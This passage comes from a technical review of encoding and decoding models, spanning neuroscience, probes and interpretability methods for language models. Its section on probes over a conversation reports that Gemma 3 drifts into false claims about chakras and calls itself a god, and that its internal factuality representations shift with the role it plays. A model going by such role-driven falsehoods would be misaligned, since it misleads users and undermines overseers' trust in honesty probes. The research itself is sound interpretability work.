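| 90° | 84% | 50% | 76% |
| 120° | 84% | 31% | 69% |
| 180° | 84% | 16% | 50% |

With enough trials, a score of 69 percent would be highly significant, even though the code had turned two thirds of the way toward an unrelated one. Significant generalization therefore shows that two codes overlap, not that they are the same. *Static and dynamic coding in distinct cell types during associative learning* treats stability as a continuum and measures how much lower accuracy is off the diagonal.

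Scores below chance mean that the code has turned by more than 90 degrees. King and Dehaene describe an experiment by Carlson and others in which a decoder learned to predict an image's position from activity at the image's onset. The decoder scored below chance at the image's offset, which suggests that the pattern had returned with its sign reversed. King and Dehaene leave open why such reversals occur.

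A decoder's failure to generalize across time does not rule out a stable readout, as the table's last column shows. After a 90-degree turn, a decoder that adds the two units' responses scores 76 percent at both times. The classes keep the same order and separation along the direction (1, 1) but swap places along (1, −1). The decoder trained at the earlier time gives both directions equal weight, so their contributions cancel at the later time.

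### Working memory in prefrontal cortex

The stability of codes matters for theories of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly. In the classic account, neurons in prefrontal cortex keep firing in a fixed pattern that represents the remembered item. Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, tested this with recordings from 627 neurons in two monkeys. Each trial began with one of three pictures, shown for 500 ms as a cue. The monkeys had learned which target went with each cue and had to wait for it through up to three other pictures, with delays of 400 to 800 ms between pictures.

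The researchers trained decoders to identify the cue from activity in 50 ms windows. Decoders trained on activity from 100 to 150 ms after cue onset worked only until about 200 ms. Those trained on activity from 200 to 250 ms worked from about 150 to 300 ms, and those trained on activity from 400 to 450 ms continued to work into the delay. Decoders trained and tested at the same time point were most accurate at around 200 ms and stayed fairly accurate afterwards, so the activity still carried information about the cue when the early decoders failed.

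The delay pattern did not resemble the response to the expected target either. Stokes and colleagues suggest that the cue temporarily changes the strength of connections between neurons, so the network responds differently to the next stimulus. In support of this, the response to a neutral picture, which was never a target, depended on the preceding cue. But the recordings did not measure connection strength, and the researchers mention other mechanisms that could produce the same effect.

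A code that changed throughout the delay would be hard to use because, according to *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, a downstream area would have to track how every neuron's tuning changes. Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, found that this tracking may not be necessary. The activity of individual prefrontal neurons changed strongly over time, but the population maintained a stable representation of the remembered stimulus. Such a representation occupies a stable subspace, a set of directions in activity space along which the remembered values keep their arrangement while activity changes along other directions.

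These findings conflict less than they seem to. Stokes and colleagues saw rapid change mainly while the cue was being processed, and the code they found during the delay was fairly stable. The task may also matter. They point out that when monkeys remember a location and then look at it, prefrontal neurons tend to fire most for the same location during the cue, the delay and the response. The monkeys can prepare that eye movement at once, but they cannot yet prepare a response when the cue stands for an arbitrary target.

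However, a single decoder that works at several times is weak evidence for a dedicated stable code. In the example with a 90-degree turn, the two units could be separate groups of neurons that fire one after the other, and adding their responses would still give 76 percent. A better test leaves some times out of training and tests the decoder on them. If a third group took over at a third time, a decoder that sums the first two groups would perform at chance then. If instead half of the signal variance lay along a direction shared by all three times, and the rest along a different direction each time, a decoder trained on two times would score 72 percent on the third.

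### Overlapping speech sounds

A changing code may be useful when new input arrives before the brain has finished processing the old. Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022), in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, studied this with phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. They recorded MEG while 21 people listened to two hours of stories containing 50,518 phonemes. They first removed the part of the signal that loudness and pitch could predict, then decoded features such as whether the speaker's vocal cords were vibrating.

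A phoneme lasted 78 ms on average, but its features remained decodable for about 300 ms, so the brain was processing several phonemes at once. The pattern a decoder learned at any one moment was informative for only about 80 ms. By the time the next phoneme reached a given stage, the previous one had usually moved on to a different pattern. This would help the brain distinguish "pets" from "pest", because the pattern for each sound depends partly on how long ago it was heard.

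Decoders trained on phonemes at the start of words also worked at four other positions. Their peak scores at those positions were 23 to 37 percent of the explainable variance, compared with 71 percent at the start of words. The features therefore have a partly shared code across positions, rather than a completely separate code for each position, which could also have kept the phonemes apart. The lower scores could reflect an additional code for position or other differences between the sounds at each position.

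Gwilliams and colleagues also decoded the time since phoneme onset, and their estimates correlated with the true time at 0.87. The signal therefore contains information about elapsed time, but this does not show that the brain attaches a time to each sound's features, because a response common to all phonemes could produce the same result. The evidence for a moving code comes mainly from the generalization matrix, where the effects are statistically reliable but small, since ordinary decoding accuracy was only about 51 to 52 percent.

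### What can distort the matrix

A weakening signal can look like a changing code. Suppose the coding direction stays the same, but d′ falls from 3 to 1. A decoder trained early scores 93 percent at first and 69 percent later. A decoder trained at the later time would also score only 69 percent then, so researchers need to compare each score with the diagonal score at the same test time. In a simulation by King and Dehaene with slowly increasing activity, decoders trained on strong signals and tested on weak ones did better than decoders trained on weak signals and tested on strong ones. The amount of training data also affects scores.

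A shift in overall activity can also lower accuracy without changing how the classes differ. If both averages in the example move by 2 along the first unit's axis, to (3, 0) and (1, 0), the old decoder assigns almost every trial to the same class, and its accuracy falls from 84 to 58 percent. King and Dehaene therefore prefer the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random trial from one class gets a higher decoder output than a random trial from the other. The AUC stays at 92 percent after the shift.

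In *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory*, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2020) used EEG to measure responses to brief stimuli presented while people remembered an orientation. The overall neural state clearly differed between responses at different times, but the coding scheme for the remembered orientation was stable.

Variable latency has the opposite effect and can make a sequence of different codes look like one sustained code. Suppose the code switches from one pattern to an orthogonal one in every trial, but later in some trials than in others. If three quarters of trials show the first pattern at an early time, and three quarters show the second pattern at a later time, the average coding directions are proportional to (3, 1) and (1, 3), with the two patterns as axes. The angle between these averages is 53 degrees, although the code turns by 90 degrees in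 every trial.

MEG and EEG sensors add another difficulty, since each picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain. Different populations of neurons can therefore produce the same pattern at the sensors, for the same reason that position looked independent of orientation in V1 voxels. This weakens the inference in *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events*, which takes generalization between two times as a sign that similar populations are active at both. Mixing cannot make identical patterns of activity look different, though, as Soto and Narasiwodeyar point out. So if the sensors stay in place and the signal is strong enough, a failure to generalize is stronger evidence that the activity changed than successful generalization is that it stayed the same.

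### Modeling all times together

A generalization matrix compares two times at once, usually for a single decoded variable. Researchers can test stability more fully with a model that predicts the patterns for all conditions at all times. They treat every combination of condition and time as a separate row of U, so K conditions and T times give KT rows. The second-moment matrix G then contains inner products between patterns at different times as well as within each time. For the example with a 60-degree turn, G multiplied by the two units is:

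| 2G | Early, class A | Early, class B | Late, class A | Late, class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, class A | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Early, class B | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late, class A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Late, class B | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

A separate RSA at each time would miss the turn, because the entries within each time would be the same for any angle. In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) found that in four monkeys performing memory-guided eye movements, the geometry of the patterns remained stable even in phases of the task when the population code was changing. The code changed because different neurons took part at different times and individual neurons changed their selectivity.

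The entries between times reveal the turn. If the features and their weight prior predict the geometry MΩMᵀ, a simple model for the part of G that relates times s and t is

G_st = g_s g_t ρ_st MΩMᵀ,

where g_s is the signal strength at time s, and ρ_st is the similarity between the codes at the two times. A sustained code predicts a ρ of 1 for every pair of times, and a chain predicts values near 0 except for neighboring times. A reactivated code predicts that ρ rises again later. In the example, ρ is cos θ, or 0.5.

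Modeling signal strength separately from the similarity of patterns across time keeps a fading signal from being mistaken for a code whose patterns change. Including a separate average for each time as a nuisance effect prevents the same mistake when overall activity shifts. PCM can then compare the hypotheses by their likelihood. Alternatively, an encoding model can include two copies of the features, one with the same weights at all times and one with different weights at each time. The variance explained only by the second copy measures how much of the response a fixed code fails to explain.

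The same matrix shows how well a fixed readout could work. With f set to 1 for class A and −1 for class B at both times, the signal power computed from 2G is 4 without a turn, 3 after a turn of 60 degrees, 2 after 90 and 0 after 180. These values fall along with the accuracy of the decoder trained on both times.

The joint model still can't recover differences that the sensors have lost, and it would need to model latency explicitly to undo the blurring. Noise shared by neighboring moments can also bias the result. Researchers can prevent this by multiplying patterns from different trials, as the crossnobis estimator does with runs, or by modeling the noise over time.

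### Probes over a conversation

In a language model, successive turns of a conversation can take the place of moments after a stimulus. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They paired yes-or-no questions with both answers and trained the probes on the model's activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". Testing such a probe after each turn of a longer conversation gives roughly one row of a temporal generalization matrix.

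A probe trained without preceding conversation cleanly separated the answers to new questions, but its scores reversed after the user announced an "opposite day" and the conversation included a few wrong answers. This suggested the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, which usually matches the facts. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so the probe had to find a direction that worked in both settings.

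They then replayed two conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it makes claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Their score was the probe's output for the factual answer minus its output for the non-factual one, summed over questions. The score stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

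This differs from the turning code in the earlier example. If the whole factuality direction had turned, the probe should have failed on general questions too. The direction probably stayed largely in place, while the answers on one topic switched sides along it. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on general questions was 99 percent without a conversation and 95 percent after either conversation, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 percent to 0.

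Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. When they used a script in which two models argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. These results fit the role-playing account, but the experiments do not identify the mechanism and cover only a few conversations. The correct answers about machine consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is the clearer test.

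However, the probe's scores do not simply mirror the model's answers. When the researchers added a final turn in which the model criticized its claims about chakras, the scores for that topic partly recovered. The scores for general questions fell, though the model still answered about 95 percent of them correctly.

Checking the probe only on general questions late in the conversation would have missed most of the problem. Lampinen and colleagues also changed the activations just before the model answered, along a direction that made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation. The same change made "no" more likely on questions about chakras after the chakra conversation, but it still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation.

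## Predicting network activations from hypothesized variables

The probe for factual answers was a decoding model. An encoding probe reverses the regression and predicts each unit's activation in a layer as a weighted sum of hypothesized variables. The equation is still U = MW, with units in place of voxels, but several of the obstacles in brain recordings are absent.

### An encoding test without measurement noise

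In a network, the researcher can record every unit, so differences between units cannot cancel out as they can within a voxel. The activations are also free of measurement noise, so the noise ceiling is an R² of 1 if any random elements in the network are turned off. Activations for new inputs are easy to collect, so a researcher who suspects there was too little training data can add more until the held-out score stops rising.

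If the score levels off at 0.67, the remaining third of the variance comes from the network's response to the input, but the model fails to predict it. Either the hypothesis lacks a variable or the map has the wrong form, and it can be hard to say which. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for all other nouns. Half of the nouns are plural, half are subjects, and the two properties are independent. A linear model with "plural" and "subject" as its features explains 67 percent of the variance, and adding their product as a third feature raises this to 100 percent. The researcher could say that the first model lacked the variable "plural subject", or that it had the right variables and needed a nonlinear map.

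A perfect score can also be uninformative, because the network itself maps the raw text or sound exactly to its activations. As with brain data, the map from the hypothesized variables to the activations has to be too simple to perform the system's computation.

### An encoding probe for speech and text

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) compared encoding and decoding probes on the same networks. They mainly studied wav2vec2, a speech network with 12 layers of 768 units, trained on 960 hours of unlabeled audiobook recordings. They used this base version, a version tuned to transcribe speech, and one they tuned themselves to identify speakers. They also studied BERT, a text network.

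The decoding probes predicted the speaker (out of about 250) or the speech sound from the activations at a single moment. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, for some layers of the base version.

| Layer | Speaker | Speech sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

At their best layers, the probes reached 94.5 percent accuracy for speakers and 70.3 percent for speech sounds. The two tasks differ in difficulty, and accuracy does not measure how much of the network's activity a variable accounts for, so these scores don't show that the network represents speakers more strongly.

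For the encoding probe, Shen and colleagues described each moment of speech with five feature sets.

| Feature set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustic | 25 measurements of a very short stretch of sound, such as loudness and pitch |
| Phonetic | The probability of each speech sound |
| Speaker | One yes-or-no feature per speaker |
| Syntactic | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's syntax tree, position in the sentence, sentence length |
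| Lexical | A list of 100 numbers for the word, the same in every context |

They fitted a ridge regression from all the features to the activations, using about 230,000 moments of speech (or about 180,000 pieces of words for BERT) and holding out a fifth of the data for testing. They scored the model by its unexplained variance, UV = 1 − R². They then removed one feature set at a time and refitted the model, choosing the penalty again. The resulting increase in UV is the removed set's unique variance, as in variance partitioning, so all the feature sets have scores on the same scale. For example, if UV rises from 0.50 to 0.53 without the phonetic features, their unique variance is 0.03.

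At every layer of the base version, including layer 12, where the decoding probe recognized the speaker 94.5 percent of the time, removing the acoustic features raised UV more than removing the speaker features did. The phonetic features also contributed more than speaker identity. In the version tuned for transcription, speaker identity contributed even less, and the phonetic features contributed more in the upper layers than they did in the base version.

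The version tuned to identify speakers gave very different results. In its last four layers, the full model explained most of the variance. From about layer 7 onward, removing the acoustic or phonetic features made almost no difference, while removing the speaker features brought UV close to 1. Since the speaker features can predict only one average pattern per speaker, these layers must produce nearly the same pattern for a given speaker, whatever that person is saying. Yet a decoding probe could recognize speech sounds from these layers well above the baseline. A decoder can use a small difference between patterns if little else obscures it, even if that difference adds almost nothing to the total variance.

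This result may not hold for speech that the network has not learned to classify. Shen and colleagues tuned the network on the same 100 hours of recordings that they used for the probes. Another speaker-identification network, tuned on different recordings, gave results much like those of the base version. Shen and colleagues mention differences in the recordings and the tuning procedure as possible reasons.

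### Syntax and vocabulary

The second experiment addressed an old worry that probes for syntax may succeed by recognizing words, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. If that were the whole explanation, removing the syntactic features from a model that also had the lexical ones would not raise UV. Removing them did raise UV in BERT and in both the base and transcription versions of wav2vec2, though removing the lexical features raised it more in all three. Both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech networks. Tuning for transcription made the activations somewhat harder to predict overall but increased the contributions of both feature sets.

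The comparison between the two sets is less reliable than it looks because the lexical set has more dimensions. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical set from 100 numbers to 25, it kept about 57 percent of its contribution, and with 10 numbers it kept about 29 percent. They therefore trust comparisons of the same feature set across networks more. In the speaker experiment, they also shuffled a feature set among the data points instead of removing it, which keeps the number of features constant, and got nearly the same results.

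The syntactic set has a different problem because it includes the word's position and the length of the sentence, and BERT receives each token's position as input. The lexical features contain almost no information about position (they predict it with an R² of 0.012), so position alone could produce unique variance for "syntax". Removing position and length in one test and the grammatical features in another would show how much of the effect is grammatical. The lexical features also measure word identity imperfectly, so, as in the scene areas, other features that correlate with it can explain variance that the lexical features miss.

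### Conditional probing

Researchers can also control for correlated variables with decoding probes. They often train one probe on a layer and another on a baseline, such as the network's input embedding, which gives a word the same vector in every context. They then subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this subtraction can hide what the layer contributes.

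Suppose the baseline identifies the part of speech of 90 percent of words, because most words are unambiguous. A layer that encodes only how the ambiguous words are being used might score 40 percent by itself. The subtraction gives −50 points, as if the layer contained nothing of interest. But a probe that receives both might score 97 percent, so the layer adds 7 points to the baseline. Conditional probing measures this gain,

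Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where B is the baseline, φ the layer's activations, and 0 a string of zeros that takes the place of the activations in the second probe.

With a suitable score, the gain is an estimate of usable information in bits:

I_V(φ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ).

Here Y is the variable, and V is the set of probes that the researcher allows. H_V is the remaining uncertainty about Y, measured as the lowest average −log p(correct label) that any probe in V can achieve. The restriction to V matters because the information that a linear probe can use may increase as the network processes its input. Ordinary mutual information cannot increase from layer to layer, since everything in a layer was already in the input. For example, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version.

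Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on the language model ELMo, which has two layers above its input embedding. In the ordinary comparison, information about part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was of information that the input embedding already supplied. In the 12-layer network RoBERTa, part-of-speech information beyond the embedding also lasted into deeper layers than the ordinary comparison suggested. For sentiment and the names of people and places, conditional probing did not change the trend across layers.

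Conditional probing uses the same subtraction as unique variance, but predicts in the opposite direction. It measures how much a layer adds to a baseline in predicting one variable, while an encoding probe measures how much a variable adds to others in predicting the layer's activations. The two methods can give different results. In the speaker-identification network, for example, speech sounds explain almost none of the variance, but conditional probing could still find usable information about them.

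### Scoring an explanation by the activations it predicts

The hypothesis about a unit can also be a sentence in English. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure, GPT-4 received five text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then received only the explanation and new text and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

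OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* tests a written explanation of a neuron by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations. This amounts to an encoding model with a single feature, whose values are GPT-4's predictions. A correlation of 0.8 between predicted and actual activations means that the feature explains 64 percent of the variance once a slope and an intercept are fitted. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, reached that score, and the paper acknowledges that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. A low score could mean that the explanation was wrong, that GPT-4 applied it badly, or that the neuron responds to several unrelated things and has no short explanation.

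Researchers have since applied the method mostly to the features of sparse autoencoders, and have added tests that need less computation. In "detection", a language model uses the explanation to judge whether an excerpt activates the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate it. The tests penalize different errors. For example, EleutherAI describes a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" covers every case where the feature activates but is too broad, and simulating activations is biased toward such explanations.

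A high score does not guarantee that the explanation was needed to achieve it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The strongest activation tended to be at the center of the excerpt, so a rule that checked only whether the central token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for language models that had read the explanations. Predicting activations was a better test of the explanations. On text cut at random points, the average correlation for 49 features was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The explanations therefore contain information about the activations, though a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only 11 percent of the variance.

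The choice of test excerpts also affects the scores. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the steps of the procedure for two language models. For the smaller one, the random draw of excerpts accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7 percent. Different draws also produced different lists of the best-explained features. Using more excerpts should reduce this problem, and the supply of inputs is unlimited, but *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that simulation requires a fairly large language model and is expensive to run.

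Anthropic (2026) extended the idea from single units to whole activation vectors. In its natural language autoencoders, one language model turns a vector into an English description and another reconstructs the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which is usually measured by the fraction of variance explained, or R². *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an R² of 0.70 for an autoencoder trained on activations of the language model Qwen.

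That is a high score, but the map from description to activation is itself a language model. If the description only summarized the text so far, this model could compute much of the activation from the summary, much as the original network computed it from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the model that writes the descriptions and the model that maps them back to activations both start training on pairs of activations and summaries of the preceding text.

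*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence that the descriptions contain more than a summary of the text. Qwen3-8B had to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text. However, the model that writes the descriptions may have drawn some of these inferences itself.

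### Variance and importance

A variable that explains more of a layer's variance is not necessarily more important to the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this relationship in networks whose task they had designed.

In the basic experiment in *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to output two independent variables from 32 yes-or-no inputs. The easy variable was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The trained network computed both perfectly for new inputs, using the same kind of linear readout from the layer before. The researchers then used linear regression to predict that layer's activations from each variable, as an encoding probe does. They found that the easy variable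 explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent.

A variable can explain little of the variance in a network's activations and still be decoded exactly. Suppose the easy and hard variables are each 1 or −1, and the network has two units. The first unit's activation is three times the easy variable, and the second's equals the hard one. The easy variable then explains 90 percent of the variance and the hard one 10 percent, but readout weights of 1/3 and 1 recover both exactly. In a noisy brain, the variable with less signal power would be harder to read, but in a network without noise, the next layer's weights can compensate for any difference in scale.

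An intervention confirmed that the weakly represented variable mattered. For each variable, the researchers computed the average difference between activations with and without it, then shifted the activations by a positive or negative multiple of that difference. This could reverse the network's answer about either variable for every input without affecting its answer about the other. The hard variable needed a smaller change. A small contribution from speaker identity in the transcription network therefore does not show that the network makes little use of it. Sparse autoencoders are also biased toward features with high variance, because they are trained to minimize squared error.

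Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard variable first. Another part arises because a network can compute the hard variable through various intermediate steps, and an encoding model that contains only the final answer misses the variance due to those steps. The gap disappeared when the researchers had the network learn the hard variable first and used one feature for every combination of the relevant inputs. A richer hypothesis can recover some of the missing variance, but the researcher has to know which inputs matter.

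Variables that were rarely present also explained less variance, partly because they vary less themselves. A yes-or-no variable that is true 10 percent of the time has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one that is true half the time. If both changed the activations by the same amount, the rarer one would explain only 36 percent as much variance.

The bias toward easy variables is common, but some image networks represented shape more strongly than color even though they learned color faster. A researcher therefore cannot correct the scores with a general rule about difficulty.

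One reply is that calling the differences a bias is misleading, because variance has real consequences. A strongly represented variable takes a larger disturbance to reverse. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations, using labels that both variables predicted well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy variable. They also cite work by Fel and others on a network trained on ordinary photographs, where simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, though complex ones still contributed. Variance may therefore be a reasonable first guess about a variable's importance. Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with this reply, but note that an analysis guided by variance can still miss variables the network needs.

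Changing the measure does not obviously help. Similarity analyses gave much the same results with cosine distance, which depends less directly on variance. Ignoring variance altogether would give every direction in the activity space equal weight, including those that have no effect on the output. In the network with two outputs, at most two directions in the last layer before the output can affect its answers.

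Even a perfect account of one layer would leave out what later layers do with its activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* points out that changing the later layers can entirely change a network's function without changing the activations under study. Interventions can detect such effects, but researchers usually choose their targets with the same variance-driven methods, so they may never test a weakly represented variable. A strong intervention on one variable can also overwhelm the contributions of others and make that variable look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from as complete a description of the network's behavior as possible and looking for behavior that the known variables do not control. A missing variable would be easy to notice this way in a network with two outputs, but a language model has too many behaviors to check them all.

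## Whether the predicted activity is what the system uses

A good score for an encoding or decoding model does not show that the system uses what the model describes. Whether the system uses it is a causal question. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions each kind of model supports. They found that these conclusions depend on the experiment as well as on whether the model is an encoding or decoding model.

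### Setting a stimulus and recording a response

In a stimulus-based experiment, the condition comes before the brain activity. For example, researchers play a sound and then measure the brain activity that follows. In a response-based experiment, the brain activity comes first. For example, researchers record activity before a movement and try to predict which hand the person will use. Researchers can assign stimuli at random, but not a person's responses.

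Weichwald and colleagues call a variable, such as a voxel's activity, relevant for encoding if its distribution differs between conditions. They call it relevant for decoding if removing it makes the best possible decoder worse, even when the decoder can use all the other measured variables.

When researchers randomize the stimulus, any neural variable that is relevant for encoding must be an effect of the stimulus, because later activity cannot have caused the stimulus and randomization rules out a common cause. When they instead relate neural activity to a subject's response, relevance for encoding is ambiguous, because the activity may cause the response or both may depend on something unmeasured. A decoding result alone does not show whether a variable is a cause or an effect in either kind of experiment.

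The rule for stimuli applies only to what the researcher randomized. In the earlier film-clip example, a researcher could randomize the clips, but genre and visual energy would still vary together. A relation between genre and a voxel's activity would show that the choice of clip affects the voxel, but not that genre does.

### What the two models add to each other

A small graph from Weichwald and colleagues shows how a variable can help a decoder without being an effect of the stimulus:

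S → X₁ ← X₂.

The stimulus S and the brain variable X₂ both affect X₁, but not each other. Suppose S and X₂ are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₁ is their sum.

| S | X₂ | X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

A decoder that uses only X₁ has to guess when X₁ is 0, so it is right 75 percent of the time. A decoder that also has X₂ can compute X₁ − X₂, which always equals S. X₂ is therefore relevant for decoding, but its distribution is the same for both stimuli, so it is irrelevant for encoding. It is a suppressor variable, like voxel 2 in the example of imagined hand movements.

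The opposite pattern occurs in the chain S → X₁ → X₂, where X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. The stimulus affects X₂, but adding X₂ to a decoder that already uses X₁ does not improve it. Fitting an encoding model and a decoding model to the same data can distinguish these cases.

| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Researchers set the stimulus | Researchers record a response |
|---|---|---|---|
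| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

"Context" means that the variable affects other measured variables or shares a cause with them, as X₂ does in the first graph. Weichwald and colleagues regard such variables as informative about how the brain variables are related, though some researchers had treated them as confounds. "Direct" and "indirect" refer only to the measured variables, so an effect may look direct because nobody recorded the step in between.

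In response-based experiments, encoding and decoding results support much weaker conclusions than researchers often draw. Weichwald and colleagues discuss the proposal that the amygdala improves memory by modulating the hippocampus. If this is right, amygdala activity should predict memory by itself but add nothing once hippocampal activity is known. The same would be true if the hippocampus drove both memory and the amygdala, so the two results together would show only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory.

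Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG recordings from 17 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They separated the signal into six sources and measured the strength of each source's alpha rhythm (8 to 14 Hz). All six were relevant for encoding, but only two, in sensorimotor and visual cortex, were relevant for decoding. They concluded that the instruction directly affected at least one of those two sources and affected the other four only indirectly.

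The conclusion about the four sources depends on a failure to find an effect. The researchers classified a source as irrelevant if its p-value across the group was above 0.10. One source had a p-value of 0.126, so more data could change its classification. Rest also preceded planning in every trial, so something that changes during a trial, such as anticipation, could have produced some of the differences.

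The rules also assume that causal effects do not cancel exactly, because exact cancellation would hide a real effect. Linear models detect only linear relations, and a variable can depend on the condition without being linearly related to it, unless all the variables are jointly normal.

### Beyond encoding versus decoding

Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, argue that research on how the brain produces thought and behavior should not be framed as a choice between encoding and decoding. They constructed two systems with known linear effects and calculated the weights that encoding and decoding models would each have with unlimited data.

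In the stimulus-based system, the encoding weights equaled the true effects on all four brain variables. The decoder gave three of them a weight of zero, although the stimulus affected them all, because the remaining variable carried all the information the decoder needed. Without that variable, the decoder gave a negative weight to another variable that the stimulus increases.

Both models failed in the response-based system. The four brain variables are T, C, M and D, and the response is performance on a motor task.

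| | T | C | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on performance | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding weight | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Decoding weight, all four measured | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoding weight, M not measured | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | −0.4 |

D has the largest encoding weight but no effect on performance. T improves performance but has a negative encoding weight. The full decoder identifies only M, through which T and C affect performance. Omitting M from the decoder gives C a weight with the wrong sign.

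Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup conclude that encoding and decoding models describe data, and that these models reliably reveal causes only in cases that are "somewhat coincidental and scarce". They recommend methods designed to study cause and effect. Encoding models remain just as useful for testing how a region represents stimuli, which was the purpose Naselaris and colleagues had in mind. But researchers have to change the activity to learn whether the system uses the representation.

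### Replacing activations with predictions

In an artificial network, a researcher can overwrite any activation and let the rest of the network run. This allows a stricter test of an encoding model:

1. Fit the model that predicts a layer's activations from the hypothesized variables, as an encoding probe does.
2. Run the network on an input and replace the layer's activations with the model's predictions.
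3. Let the later layers finish, without retraining them, and measure how much of the network's behavior survives.

Replacing the network's activations with an encoding model's predictions tests how those predictions affect the later layers, which may depend on different aspects of the activity than R² does. In the earlier network whose first unit carries an easy variable and whose second carries a hard one, an encoding model with only the easy variable explains 90 percent of the variance. If its predictions replace the activations, the second unit is always 0 and the network can no longer output the hard variable. A model with only the hard variable explains 10 percent of the variance but preserves the network's output for that variable on every input.

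### Tensor products for sequences

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) reports an early version of this test on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and condense it into a single vector. Another part of the network then produces an output sequence from that vector.

Their hypothesis was that the vector is a sum of pairings between items and roles, such as "5 in first place". Each item has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products between the entries of the two. The predicted activation is

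M × flatten(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ),

where "flatten" turns the table into a list and M is a fitted linear map. For example, let the digit 5 be (1, 2), the digit 2 be (3, 0), first place (1, 0) and second place (0, 1). With one row for each entry of the role vector, the sequence 5, 2 gives the rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the sequence 2, 5 gives them in the opposite order. If every digit has the role (1, 0), both sequences give (4, 2) and (0, 0), so the order is lost.

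McCoy and colleagues used 40,000 sequences of up to six digits for training and 5,000 for testing. For each of six ways of assigning roles, they replaced the network's vector with the predicted one and counted how often the output was still correct, a measure they called "substitution accuracy".

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Neighboring digits | Place in a tree | No order |
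|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 25% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 36% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

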